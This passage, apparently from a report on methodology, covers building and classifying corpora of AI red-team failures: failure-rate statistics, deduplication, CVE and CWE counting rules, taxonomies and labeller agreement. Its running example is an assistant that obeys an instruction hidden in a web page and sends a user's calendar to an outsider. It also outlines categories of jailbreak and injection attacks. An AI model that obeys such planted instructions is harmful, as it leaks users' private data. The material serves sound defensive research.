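The centre is a little above 14% because the formula pulls small samples towards 50%. This is useful when the observed failure rate is close to 0% or 100%. For 0 failures in 50 runs, a simpler textbook formula gives an interval of 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the runs prove the assistant safe. The Wilson interval is 0% to 7.1%. For one failure in a single run, the Wilson interval is 20.7% to 100%. That is about as much as we can learn from a single screenshot, and even that assumes the tester did not try several times and post only the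 run in which the assistant failed.

More runs narrow the interval slowly. If the assistant failed in 28 of 200 runs, again 14%, the interval would be 9.9% to 19.5%, so four times as many runs would roughly halve the width. Suppose a developer announces a repair, and the next version reveals the calendar in 3 of 50 runs. The observed rate has fallen from 14% to 6%, but the new interval is 2.1% to 16.2%, and 50 runs of each version are too few to show an improvement.

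The calculation depends on how the tester does the runs. The tester should start each one in a fresh conversation and reset the calendar and the assistant's memory, because an assistant that remembers an earlier run may repeat what it did then. The tester should also decide in advance to do 50 runs instead of stopping at a convenient moment. The total should exclude the run in which the tester first noticed the leak, since that run is in the record only because the assistant leaked. Even then, the interval applies only to this request, this page and this version of the assistant. A small change to the hidden instruction could produce a very different rate.

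### Checking the entries

Creators of defect corpora differ widely in how much they check. Of the 151 corpora that Zhu and colleagues surveyed, 62 (41.1%) had creators who inspected every bug by hand, and another 19 (12.6%) had creators who inspected some. Creators reproduced bugs for 39 corpora (25.8%), usually by running the faulty program and watching it fail. Some did both. Others checked nothing, either because they had too many entries or because they trusted their collection method to let in few mistakes.

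Collections that are checked more thoroughly tend to be smaller. The median corpus has 260 entries where people inspected every entry, 225 where they reproduced the bugs, and 5,565 where they inspected only some of the entries. Automation can make it possible to reproduce more bugs, and the largest reproduced corpus has about 168,000 entries. BugSwarm, for example, uses saved build logs and configurations to recreate the conditions under which each program failed. An AI team with complete exchanges and settings could write a similar script to replay its records.

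A sample can also be used to filter out unreliable categories. One group sorted its bugs into types automatically, checked 50 of each type by hand and kept only the types classified with more than 90% accuracy. An AI team with thousands of contest attacks could do the same, although 50 is again a small number. A type with 46 correct entries out of 50 would pass at 92%, but its Wilson interval runs from 81% to 97%.

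Inspecting an AI record means checking whether the evidence shows what the reporter says it shows, and whether that behaviour goes against what the system was supposed to do. These checks correspond to the first two stages of the procedure that Cattell and colleagues propose. The second can require a specialist. The DEF CON panel had to work out whether a chemical formula described a dangerous or illegal substance, and it consulted legal experts on other reports. It also had to deal with requests that were harmful only if the person asking had bad intentions, and with depictions that are taboo in one culture and celebrated in another. Cattell and colleagues want an independent panel to hear appeals, because the company that made the model may be the only party able to verify a flaw and also has an interest in denying it. Inspectors make mistakes too, as errors in vulnerability datasets show.

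Reproduction separately tests whether the failure happens again. A successful reproduction is strong evidence that the failure is real, but failing to reproduce it is much weaker evidence that it isn't, especially after only a few tries. If the assistant actually reveals the calendar 14% of the time, a checker who runs the test five times has a 47% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.86⁵). Twenty runs reduce that chance to about 5%. "Could not reproduce" therefore means little unless the record also gives the number of runs.

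These statuses would cover most records:

- *Reproduced*: somebody other than the reporter saw the failure on the same version, and the record gives the number of runs.
- *Evidence checked*: an inspector found that the logs or transcript support the report, but nobody has rerun it.
- *Not reproduced*: somebody reran it under the same conditions without seeing the failure, and the record gives the number of runs.
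- *Cannot be rerun*: the conditions no longer exist or are unknown, and the record says which.
- *Disputed*: the developer or another party disagrees, and the record gives their reason.

A record can have more than one status. For example, an inspector may have checked the evidence for a failure that nobody can now rerun.

### Reports that nobody can rerun

Many reports about commercial systems will be in this position, because the company has since changed, repaired or withdrawn the model. Cattell and colleagues point out that users often can't even see which version they have. Deleting these records would remove most of the history of closed models and leave mostly reports about models that anyone can download. It would also remove the failures that developers took seriously enough to fix.

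It is better to keep the record, explain why the test cannot be rerun, and describe the remaining evidence. A complete, dated log is much stronger evidence than a screenshot, and a screenshot is stronger than a journalist's paraphrase. FLARE-AI has an optional field for a session identifier, which the developer can sometimes use to find the original exchange in its logs. If the developer confirms the exchange, the team can record that as evidence even though the model is no longer available.

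It is also worth trying the same attack on the replacement model, but the result belongs in a new entry. If the new assistant protects the calendar in all 50 runs, that doesn't make the report about the old one any more or less credible. Cattell and colleagues recommend keeping the data behind every accepted report and repeating the test periodically, since a flaw that disappears in one version can return in a later one.

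### Three kinds of duplicate

The same failure can enter a corpus many times, and AI tools are making this worse in software. In July 2026, the CVE Program (2026), which runs the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, held a forum on bugs found by AI. Participants complained of duplicates, false positives and bugs that the AI had made up. One speaker said the length of AI-written reports made genuine findings harder to assess, and asked for the minimum detail needed to understand and reproduce the issue. AI-written red-team reports will presumably cause the same problems.

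A program can easily find duplicates with the same text by ignoring differences in spacing and capital letters. It should also compare the model and version, because one prompt tried on two models is a single attack with two results, and both results are worth keeping.

A *near copy* has slightly different wording, or asks for a different harmful thing in the same way. Security researchers warned Longpre and colleagues that near copies could flood a reporting system, and suggested searching by similarity of meaning instead of exact matching. A program that does this converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers, and flags the closest pairs for a person to review. The reviewer should link near copies and keep them all, since changing one word can turn an attack that fails into one that works. Dziemian and colleagues' contest included 63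 versions of one template. Counting them as separate discoveries would greatly exaggerate their variety, but keeping only one would discard the evidence about which wordings succeed.

Two reports can also describe the same weakness even when their texts have nothing in common. For example, one tester might hide an instruction in a web page and obtain a calendar, while another hides one in an email and obtains a list of contacts. Comparing the texts won't reliably match these reports, and searching by attack name may not either, because one attack can have many names. Someone therefore has to decide whether the reports describe one weakness or two.

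### How the CVE rules count vulnerabilities

Software security has a well-developed way of making this decision. Each entry in the CVE catalogue has its own identifier, and because hundreds of companies and other organisations can assign identifiers, they need common rules to avoid one counting three vulnerabilities where another counts one. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, rest mainly on whether a developer could fix one problem without fixing the other. If so, the two normally get separate identifiers. If a program writes past the end of its allotted memory only when a number elsewhere has grown too large for its storage space, the two errors count as one vulnerability. An organisation that is unsure whether two problems can be fixed separately should assign a single identifier.

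When several products have the same problem, the number of identifiers depends on their code. Products that share the vulnerable code share one identifier. Products should get separate identifiers if the mistake arose independently in each, or if nobody has been able to compare their code. Doubt about shared code therefore leads to several identifiers, although doubt about repairs leads to one.

The rules also apply to AI products, and an organisation may not accept or refuse a case solely because it involves AI. However, they assume that a vulnerability has an identifiable fix. Cattell and colleagues explain that this often isn't true of a model, because its developer may have to retrain it, change its design or even redefine its purpose. There is also no clear line between a model that an attacker has exploited and one that has made a mistake.

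Whether the calendar and contacts reports describe one weakness or two depends on a repair that the developer may not have chosen yet. If the developer makes the assistant ask the user before sending anything to an outsider, that change could stop both leaks, and the reports count as one weakness. If the developer instead removes hidden text from web pages, the email attack still works, and they count as two. Retraining might stop both attacks, or only the wordings in the training examples. Using a single identifier in cases of doubt would not help much, because it could merge hundreds of quite different attacks into one entry for the model obeying instructions it should ignore.

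The shared-code test is also hard to apply. Two products built on the same downloadable model share its weights, and it seems reasonable to treat those as shared code. But two closed models from rival companies may fail on the same attack because their developers used similar training data or methods, which outsiders can't inspect.

People also disagree about which part of the system has the weakness. The title of NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* states one position. When an attacker copies a model by sending it many queries, for instance, NVIDIA holds that the model is working normally and the weakness is in how the surrounding service controls access and handles output. Minutes of the CVE Board, which approves the counting rules, record a similar view that most AI issues arise in applications. This view suits the calendar case well, since a web-browsing assistant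 can't leak private data that the application never let it access. It is less helpful when a model gives dangerous advice in plain conversation, because there may be no access control to repair.

Even specialists' categories can be uncertain. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard list of the root causes of software vulnerabilities, has an entry for programs that fail to separate instructions from other text when they build a prompt. According to the guidance for that entry, as published by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, jailbreaks and instructions from untrusted outside sources may have a different root cause.

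One CVE rule also works well for AI red-team reports. Bypassing a detection method known to be imperfect should not normally count as a vulnerability, unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or badly implemented. By that standard, a single harmful prompt that got past WildGuard at DEF CON would not count, but the decision to let OLMo answer a prompt that WildGuard had flagged might.

A corpus team should keep every report as its own record and add a separate, revisable label for the weakness it seems to share with others, and the reason for that label. In the calendar case, the reason might be that both leaks would stop if the assistant had to ask before sending data out. The team can then publish a count for each level, for example 120 reports, 90 different texts, 40 groups of near copies and 6 suspected weaknesses. The last number will change most as developers test repairs and learn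 which attacks still work. CVE organisations may likewise merge or split entries after publication. When they withdraw a published identifier, they must explain why, and they consider how widely people already use it.

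## Designing the classification scheme

A team with several hundred checked records needs a taxonomy to count and compare them. Software engineers have used two different designs. With Orthogonal Defect Classification (ODC), which came out of IBM, programmers answer a few separate questions about every bug. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the list of root causes that security specialists use, is one large hierarchy maintained by the non-profit MITRE.

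### Orthogonal Defect Classification

Before ODC, software teams mostly either counted bugs as though they were all alike or analysed their causes one at a time, which was far more work. Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues (1992), in *Orthogonal Defect Classification*, wanted a method cheap enough to use on every bug. They concentrate on two attributes:

- *Defect type* is what the programmer had to change to fix the bug. The eight types are function, interface, checking, assignment, timing, build, documentation and algorithm. A function defect requires a formal design change, for example, while an assignment defect requires a few lines of code, such as a corrected starting value.
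- *Trigger* is the condition that allowed the bug to surface, such as a heavy workload, recovery from a crash or a new hardware platform.

A bug's type and trigger are separate because bugs of the same type can have different triggers. Classifying a bug took from under a minute to four minutes, and the training took about three hours.

In one pilot, function defects made up almost half of the defects found in the last stage of testing, where they should have been rare. This suggested a faulty design, which a design review would have addressed better than more testing. The researchers already knew the product had gone badly, so the pilot illustrates the method but doesn't show that it can predict trouble. Classifying bugs by trigger showed that memory corruption in IBM's MVS operating system surfaced mainly through boundary conditions, meaning values at the edge of what the program allows.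 Engineers had thought the main trigger was unlucky timing, which accounted for only 12.4% of these bugs. Inspecting the code for boundary conditions was therefore a better use of money than testing many hardware configurations.

Chillarege and colleagues warn against asking programmers at which stage of development a bug arose, because the answers are opinions that vary widely in accuracy. A programmer who has just repaired a bug knows what the repair was, so a label based on the repair is closer to a measurement.

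Defect type carries over badly to AI because many AI failures have no identifiable repair. Triggers carry over much better because a red-team report usually describes what the tester did. They were also easier to recover from old software test logs, according to *Test and Development Process Retrospective*, a case study that used only triggers for its first round of questions. A team whose reports lack detail could also start with triggers alone.

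### The Common Weakness Enumeration

CWE grew out of an earlier scheme that sorted more than 1,500 real vulnerabilities into about 290 types, according to MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge*. People had been using different names for the same problem, and some described the attack or its consequences instead of the mistake that made it possible.

The list now has 956 weaknesses at four levels of detail, called pillar, class, base and variant. "Improper input validation" is a class. The variant "improper validation of array index" is below it and covers programs that use an unchecked number to pick an item from a list. MITRE's *CVE → CWE Mapping "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance* tells analysts to choose a base or variant whenever possible, and a class only if nothing more precise is accurate. Every entry is labeled as allowed, discouraged or prohibited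 for classifying real vulnerabilities. This arrangement suits people comparing causes across thousands of products, since they can group precise entries under broader ones.

A common mistake is to choose an entry that is too broad. For MITRE's 2025 ranking of dangerous weaknesses, automatic checks flagged 9,468 (24%) of the initial 39,080 vulnerability records because their entries were too abstract, often misused or inconsistent with the wording of the record. Another mistake is to choose both an entry and its parent. One organisation did this often enough to distort the ranking, which counts every entry, so MITRE removed the parents (MITRE, *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology*, 2025).

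Users also confuse causes with outcomes. "Missing authentication" is a weakness, but "gain privileges" is what an attacker achieves by exploiting one. In Help Net Security's *The case for fixing CWE weakness patterns instead of patching one bug* (2026), Alec Summers, who leads the CWE project at MITRE, says that newcomers struggle with this distinction. Language models sometimes confuse the two as well, and those trained on bad examples repeat the errors faster and at scale.

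This distinction is even harder to make for AI. In *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* (April 2026), MITRE acknowledges that it is still difficult to tell common attacks on AI from the weaknesses behind them. For example, "prompt injection" describes what an attacker does, while the corresponding weakness, MITRE's *CWE-1427*, is in how the product builds its prompts. An analyst can rarely confirm that weakness from a transcript.

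### Facets or a tree

ODC's attributes are examples of *facets*, independent questions that labellers answer about every record. CWE is mainly a tree. Here is the calendar leak from the previous section, classified by facets:

| Facet | Label | Basis for the label |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Hidden instruction in a web page | Saved copy of the page |
| Behaviour | Sent private data to an outsider | Log of the assistant's actions |
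| Harm | Loss of privacy, potential only | The tester used a test account |
| Cause | Suspected: the model treats text on a page as instructions | No confirmed repair |
| Origin | Provoked by a tester | The tester's own report |

In a tree with the branches "privacy", "prompt injection" and "tool misuse", the calendar leak fits all three, but a rule of one label per record forces the labeller to choose. If the labeller files it under prompt injection, anyone counting privacy failures will miss it, while filing it under privacy hides it from anyone looking for hidden instructions to turn into tests.

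A tree with only harms at the top would remove the ambiguity but still lose information. It would put the calendar leak next to a case where an assistant emails somebody's appointments to the wrong colleague without any attacker being involved. The harm is the same, but the two failures need different tests. A tree could preserve every distinction by branching on each facet in turn, but with five facets of six values each, it would have 7,776 end points (6⁵), whereas a labeller who uses facets has 30 values to learn.

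Every extra facet takes labellers time and gives them another chance to make a mistake. An IEEE standard defines several dimensions to record for each software defect, but *Defect Classification and Defect Types Revisited* notes that people seldom report using it. Facets are also rarely fully independent. For instance, if an instruction is hidden, somebody nearly always planted it.

The two designs can be combined. MITRE distinguishes CWE's levels partly by how many dimensions an entry specifies, such as the behaviour, the resource and the technology. A class typically specifies one or two, and a variant three to five. Since version 5.0, released in October 2026, entries can list these dimensions explicitly, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). For AI records, a few facets, each with a short, shallow list of values, would probably work best. MITRE's *Weaknesses for Simplified Mapping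 of Published Vulnerabilities* describes a similar compromise, a two-level selection from CWE that is deliberately incomplete to make it easier to use.

### Several labels and unknown causes

Some facets need a single value, while others can take several. The calendar leak has one trigger, but a deepfake can both damage someone's reputation and cost them money. If the scheme allows both harms, the percentages for harms can add up to more than 100, so each table needs a note on whether it counts records or labels. For readers who need each record to count once, it also helps to mark one label as primary, using a written rule such as "the harm that the report describes in most detail".

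A classification scheme needs at least two codes for reports that can't be assigned a listed cause. The US National Vulnerability Database uses "noinfo" when there is too little information to choose a weakness, and "Other" when the weakness isn't on its simplified list. A large "noinfo" group means the reports need better evidence, while a large "Other" group suggests that the list lacks a category. Without these codes, labellers would have to guess, and would probably favour the most familiar cause.

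A third code, "suspected", is for informed guesses. The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) scheme for AI incidents records known and potential causes in separate fields. News reports of AI failures rarely establish a technical cause, so a scheme limited to known causes would leave most cause fields empty.

### Classification schemes for AI incidents

The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* describes three schemes. GMF covers the AI system's purpose, its technology and how it failed. A scheme from CSET classifies harms that matter to policymakers, with fields such as the sector where the system was used. The third, from the MIT AI Risk Repository, records who or what was responsible, whether the act was intentional, whether it happened before or after deployment, and which of 23 risk areas it belongs to.

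The database's editors apply these schemes side by side without merging them, which lets a policymaker and an engineer use the same incidents for different purposes. Outside groups contribute the schemes and remain responsible for them, although each scheme has to meet a standard of quality and completeness. Similar fields in two schemes may follow different rules, so readers can't safely combine them. Two labellers using MIT's scheme might also disagree about the calendar case. One might hold the person who planted the instruction responsible, and the other might choose the AI that followed it. A team can reuse these fields for its own corpus but would still have to write a rule for such cases.

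Responses to a failure can also be a facet. In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) started from a different MIT scheme, which groups 831 recommended safety measures from 13 published frameworks into 23 subcategories. They compared it with 9,705 news articles about AI incidents and found explicit responses in 6,893 of them. They added nine subcategories and four main categories: restrictions on systems, legal action, financial measures, and "Avoidance & Denial". Denial is common enough in the news, but a safety framework is unlikely to recommend it, so a scheme based only on frameworks would probably leave it out.

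The 67% increase in coverage that the researchers report is an increase in labels, not subcategories. They assigned 23,994 labels, or about 3.5 for each article with a response. Of these, 9,629 were for newly identified kinds of response, equal to 67% of the remaining 14,365. The number of subcategories rose by 39%, from 23 to 32. The researchers also labeled each article separately, so a scandal that fifty newspapers covered could count fifty times. The study is good evidence that the old scheme had gaps, but it is not good evidence of how often companies respond in each way.

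### One attack with 29 names

The most ambitious recent scheme, by Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, classifies attacks from 932 papers in a database run by Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI. They used a language model to extract every named attack on a model in use, excluding attacks on its training, and got 6,366 mentions. Merging different names for the same attack reduced these to 2,521 groups. This took more than 50 hand-made clusters of variant names, with rules to stop a general term such as "gradient-based" from absorbing a specific attack.

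One attack, usually called GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), appeared under 29 names in 376 papers. It searches for a string of odd-looking text that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request. If these names had not been merged, GCG would have been counted 29 times.

Iyer and colleagues then dropped 161 groups that weren't attacks or were out of scope, and sorted the rest into a tree with 507 end categories. A language model made 95.2% of the assignments. Human experts reviewed a sample of 200 and judged 92% to be correct.

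They also placed every category in a grid. The four rows are the attacker's aims: getting harmful output, making the system take unauthorised actions, extracting information, and disrupting the service. The six columns are techniques, which the researchers separate by the defence that each one gets around:

- *Instructional* attacks override the model's instructions.
- *Persuasion* deceives or manipulates the model.
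- *Obfuscation* disguises a request so that filters miss it.
- *Cross-modal* attacks use images, sound or video.
- *Indirect injection* plants instructions in material that the model reads.
- *Model internals* attacks mostly exploit or interfere with the model's own computation.

The grid and the tree serve different purposes. The tree lists GCG under methods for generating attacks because researchers study it that way. In the grid, it belongs under harmful output and obfuscation because the text it produces gets past input filters.

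The researchers next checked three widely used benchmarks to see which cells each one tests. HarmBench (H) covers harmful requests, while InjecAgent (I) and AgentDojo (A) cover agents that read untrusted material. Each cell below shows its number of end categories and the letters of the benchmarks that test it.

| Aim | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals |
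|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | 78 (H, partly) | 108 (H) | 125 (H) | 53 (H, partly) | 0 | 13 |
| Unauthorised action | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 (I, A) | 0 |
| Extracting information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 (I, A) | 13 |
| Disrupting service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

The benchmarks cover at most 6 of the 24 cells, or 25%. Three more benchmarks, AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, added no new cells. Iyer and colleagues write that the three main benchmarks have no cells in common, but in their own table InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two cells, and only HarmBench doesn't overlap with the others.

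### How far to trust the audit

All the papers came from Promptfoo's database, and Promptfoo doesn't publish its rules for including them. The researchers found that the database contained only 8 of the 26 relevant papers cited by an independent survey. All the attacks in the 18 missing papers still appeared in the tree, because other papers had cited them. This suggests that the tree covers well-known attacks, but it may miss new ones, which few papers have had time to cite. The researchers argue that any bias in the database would mean the neglected areas are even more neglected than they look. That holds only if the database favours popular attacks, which nobody can check without the inclusion rules.

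The source list has little effect on the 25% figure, however, because the team mapped the benchmarks by reading their documentation. The choice of benchmarks matters more. For attacks that disrupt a service, the team cites *BenchOverflow*, a 2026 paper that measures how plain-text prompts make models produce excessive output, as a source of attacks. Judging by its title, it could also count as a benchmark for a row in which the team found no benchmarks.

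The researchers designed the grid themselves and based its rows on STRIDE, a standard list of six security threats. They left out spoofing and repudiation, which they considered not applicable to attacks on a model in use. But spoofing, which means pretending to be someone else, seems applicable to agents, since a stranger who poses as an agent's owner could get it to hand over files.

The calendar leak shows another difficulty, because an assistant that opens a calendar and sends the contents away has both taken an unauthorised action and given up information. The researchers' written rule separates harmful output from unauthorised action but doesn't settle this case. Their two human experts chose the same cell for 86.1% of 115 attacks, and one of their disagreements was over whether extracting documents counted as taking over the system or stealing information. The grid also looks inconsistent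 here, because the cell for extracting information by indirect injection has no end categories, yet two benchmarks test it.

Coverage also depends on how finely the researchers divide the grid. Splitting rows or columns can raise the percentage, although they say it can only lower it. Suppose they split the harmful-output row into dangerous instructions and hateful text, and HarmBench had tested both with all four techniques. The benchmarks' coverage would then rise to 10 of 30 cells, or 33%, with no new tests.

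Finally, the 25% figure gives every cell equal weight, so a cell with one end category counts as much as a cell with 125. If each end category counts equally instead, the benchmarks cover 409 of 507, or 81%. Leaving out the two cells that HarmBench tests only partly lowers the coverage to 278, or 55%. Iyer and colleagues rightly object that weighting by categories confuses what researchers study with what is dangerous, but equal weights don't measure danger either. A company that runs an office agent would do better to weight the cells by what its agent can do and how much damage an attack would do.

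The most useful finding is that none of the six benchmarks tests attacks that disrupt a service. Adding prompts wouldn't be enough to fix this, because all six score the content of the answer. One published attack makes reasoning models produce up to 46 times as much text while still answering correctly, so a judge who reads only the answer would see nothing wrong. A benchmark for this attack has to measure length, time or cost. The model-internals column is also empty, but many of its attacks require access to the model's inner workings, so that gap matters mainly for models that people can download.

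### Splitting and adding categories

Even with 507 end categories, the tree in Iyer and colleagues' study is too coarse in places. Sixty categories each contain ten or more distinct attacks, and the largest, for altered images, has 126. Another 106 are empty. The researchers added these from other literature or by reasoning about what attackers could do. One, for example, covers instructions hidden in calendar invitations. Empty categories can help a team plan tests, as long as a label distinguishes them from reported failures.

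Splitting a category is worthwhile if the new groups need different tests or defences, if labellers can tell them apart from the evidence in a typical record, and if each group will have enough records to be useful. Size alone is a poor reason to split. The proposed split of altered images would separate typography, where the attack is writing inside the picture, from methods such as calculated changes to the image. That looks sensible because software that reads text in images might catch the writing but not the other changes. Conversely, Chillarege and colleagues say that teams can merge types that point to the same stage of development if nobody needs the extra detail.

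Any change to the categories can create a false trend. Until 2025, MITRE moved specific weaknesses into the nearest broader category on a simplified list of 130 before calculating its annual ranking. It stopped doing this in 2025, and "improper privilege management" dropped out of the top 25. According to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025), that category had 219 records under the new method, but would have had 633 if it had still included its more specific versions. A reader comparing the 2024 and 2025 lists might have thought that programmers had become much better at managing privileges.

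ODC began with five defect types, including initialization and assignment. The later list of eight leaves out initialization, and its definition of assignment uses initializing data as the example. Anyone comparing old and new assignment counts would presumably have to add the two old types together first.

An AI team can avoid most of these problems by giving each category a permanent code and each edition of the codebook a version number. Every label should include the version the labeller used. The team should never reuse a retired code, and should publish a table that links old codes to new ones. If other people's software depends on the scheme, the team can also support the old format for a while. MITRE did this in October 2026, when it released CWE 4.21 alongside version 5.0, whose new format would have broken some existing tools.

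How much relabelling is needed depends on the kind of change. Suppose version 1 has a trigger called "hidden instruction in outside material", with 120 records, and version 2 divides it into web pages, emails and other files. If the old category stays as the parent of the three new ones, all 120 labels remain correct, and the team can add detail when it has time. Records with no information about where the instruction was can keep the parent label. To compare the two versions, a reader adds the version 2 counts for the parent and its three children.

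Moving a boundary between categories takes more work. Popchanovska and colleagues' extended scheme separates "incident investigation" from "incident response". A record labelled "response" under an older scheme without that distinction might belong in either category, so the team can't use a table of codes to convert it. They would have to reread every record with the old label or start a new series of counts.

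## Labelling the records and measuring agreement

Once the categories have codes and rules, someone has to apply them to every record. In software, the person who files a bug report usually picks its category, and for years researchers who studied bugs accepted those categories without checking them.

### Bug reports that were not about bugs

Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013), in *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, checked 7,401 reports that developers had marked as fixed in five open-source Java projects. Herzig read each report and its discussion, looked at the code change if the text left any doubt, and chose a category using written rules. The 3,093 reports that Herzig thought were misfiled then went to Just, who relabelled them without seeing Herzig's new labels. They disagreed on 340 and settled those together. The paper reports 94% agreement, but 340 disagreements in 3,093 reports works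 out to 89%. The work took 725 hours, at about four minutes a report.

They judged that 42.6% of all the reports had the wrong category, and that 33.8% of those filed as bugs did not describe bugs. In one of these, a user complained that the program ignored a setting, and the developers fixed the problem by correcting a misspelling in the documentation.

These figures depend on the labelling rules. For example, a request to bring an existing feature into line with its specification counted as an improvement. Many people would call that a bug, and for AI systems, a departure from the stated policy is close to the usual meaning of failure. But improvements made up only 9.0% of the reports filed as bugs. Even if they all counted as bugs, about a quarter of those reports would still be something else.

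The mistakes in these five projects also mostly inflated the number of bugs. Only 2.8% of the feature requests and 2.3% of the improvement requests turned out to be bugs. Tantithamthavorn, McIntosh and colleagues point out in *The Impact of Mislabelling on the Performance and Interpretation of Defect Prediction* that research on wrong labels has often flipped labels at random. Random flips go both ways, so they partly cancel out in a count, unlike the mistakes here.

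Herzig and colleagues suspect that users tend to regard any problem as a bug, that many bug trackers select "bug" by default, and that developers have little reason to correct the category after fixing the problem. Missing categories probably contributed too. Two of the projects used a tracker with fewer categories, and 57% and 60% of their feature requests were misfiled, compared with at most 9% in the other three.

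The labelling errors also affect bug prediction, in which researchers use past bugs to predict which files are likely to have bugs. On average across the projects, 39% of the files that the original labels marked as defective had never had a bug, with a range from 21% to 70%. The team also tried a very simple prediction method, ranking files by their number of past bugs, and found that between 16% and 40% of the files in the worst tenth did not belong there. The study did not train more elaborate predictors on the two sets of labels, so it shows that the data such predictors rely on was faulty but not how much worse their predictions became.

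An AI corpus can inherit labels in the same way. A contest entry comes labelled with the name of the challenge it was submitted to, and a forum post with whatever its author called it. That name is worth keeping in the record as the reporter's label, in a separate field from the team's own label.

### Wrong labels in vulnerability datasets

Security researchers train programs to recognise vulnerable code, and they need far more examples than anyone can read. As a shortcut, they often find a change that repaired a vulnerability and label every function it touched as vulnerable. But a programmer may repair one function and rename something in five others in the same change, and all six get the label.

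*Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (Croft, Babar and Kholoosi, 2023) examined four widely used vulnerability datasets. In those built from real programs, between 20% and 71% of the vulnerability labels were wrong. Across all four, between 17% and 99% of the entries were duplicates. With duplicates, the same function can appear in both the training and test data, so a model gets credit for remembering it.

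*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a cleaner dataset called PrimeVul. The researchers labelled a function as vulnerable only if it was the sole function that the repair changed, or if the public description of the vulnerability pointed to it. They also removed duplicates and tested models on code written later than the training examples. One model's F1 score, which penalises both missed vulnerabilities and false alarms, was 68.26% on an older dataset, BigVul, but 3.09% on PrimeVul. The whole fall can't be attributed to the labels, because the researchers changed several things at once. Still, the older score was very weak evidence of the model's ability to find vulnerabilities.

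*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) explains that attackers often spread their intent over several messages that look harmless one at a time. If every message in a successful jailbreak were labelled as an attack, a filter trained on the individual messages would learn to flag ordinary conversation. The codebook therefore has to specify whether a label applies to a message, a conversation or a whole report.

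Some labels can come from people who know the answer. In *A comprehensive evaluation of SZZ Variants through a developer-informed oracle*, Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues (2023) wanted to know which earlier change had introduced each bug. Researchers usually work this out themselves, although they didn't write the program. Rosa's team instead searched about 24 million code changes for fixes in which the developer had named the change that caused the bug. They found 4,585 candidates and kept 2,304 after reading them. The sample is small and possibly unusual, since most developers never write such a note. Red teamers could easily supply something similar by stating which technique they were trying to use. Giarrusso and colleagues mention one public set of jailbreaks whose technique labels draw on the testers' own notes.

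### Cohen's kappa, worked twice

For most facets, nobody can confirm the correct label, so teams have two people label the same records independently and compare the results. The share of records on which they agree is easy to calculate but can make their labelling look more reliable than it is. If 90% of the records in a corpus have nothing to do with privacy, two people who label nearly every record "not privacy" will agree nearly all the time.

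Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that one would expect by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

Suppose Ana and Ben each read 100 records and decide for every record whether the system disclosed private data. The table gives their answers for two imaginary corpora, one with many privacy failures and one with few.

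| | Many privacy failures | Few privacy failures |
|---|---|---|
| Both answer no | 40 | 78 |
| Only Ana answers yes | 10 | 10 |
| Only Ben answers yes | 10 | 10 |
| Both answer yes | 40 | 2 |
| Observed agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.05 |

In the case with many privacy failures, each labeller answers yes to 50 records and no to 50. If their answers were unrelated, both would say yes to 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the records and no to another 25%, so chance agreement is 0.50. With observed agreement of 0.80, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

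Suppose two annotators check 100 records for privacy failures, which are rare, and agree on 80 of them. If each answers yes to 12 records and no to 88, chance agreement is 0.88² + 0.12² = 0.7888, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.7888) / (1 − 0.7888) = 0.05.

The low value is a warning that a count of privacy failures from either person's labels would be nearly useless, even though "80% agreement" sounds respectable. At least one of Ana and Ben found a privacy failure in 22 records of the second corpus, but both found one in only 2 of them, and unrelated answers would have produced 1.4 on average.

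Kappa depends on how common each answer is, so the same two people with the same rules can get quite different values from different mixtures of records. The lower value for the second corpus therefore doesn't show that Ana and Ben were guessing or that their codebook was worse. A hundred records is also a small sample. By a common approximation, the 95% interval for kappa runs from 0.44 to 0.76 in the first corpus and from about −0.3 to 0.4 in the second. Neither value measures whether the labels are correct, since Ana and Ben could agree perfectly and still be wrong if, for example, they both believed that a home address isn't private.

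People disagree about how to define chance agreement. El Emam and Wieczorek (1998), in *The Repeatability of Code Defect Classifications*, describe Bennett's S, which assumes that labellers choosing at random would use every category equally often. With two categories, chance agreement is always 0.50, so S is 0.60 for both corpora. El Emam and Wieczorek prefer kappa because real inspectors favour some categories. Kappa is also the safer choice for a rare failure, provided that readers can see the four counts used to calculate it.

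Cohen's kappa compares two labellers. A team with three or more can use Krippendorff's alpha, which also suits labels with a natural order, according to Third Bit's *Coding Schemes and Inter-Rater Reliability*. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and the team chooses how much weight each disagreement gets. If one person rates a harm 3 out of 4 and another rates it 4, ordinary kappa counts this the same as a disagreement between 0 and 4, while alpha can count it as a smaller one. Alpha also allows missing labels, so nobody has to label every record.

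### How well people agree on defect types

El Emam and Wieczorek tested a modified version of Chillarege and colleagues' defect types at a German company. Three inspectors, working in two pairs, looked for defects in a program of about 30,000 lines, and each recorded a type for every defect before meeting their partner. Kappa was 0.66 for the pair that logged 432 defects and 0.82 for the pair that logged 173. Under the guidelines the researchers cite, a kappa below 0.4 is inadequate, above 0.6 is good and above 0.75 is excellent.

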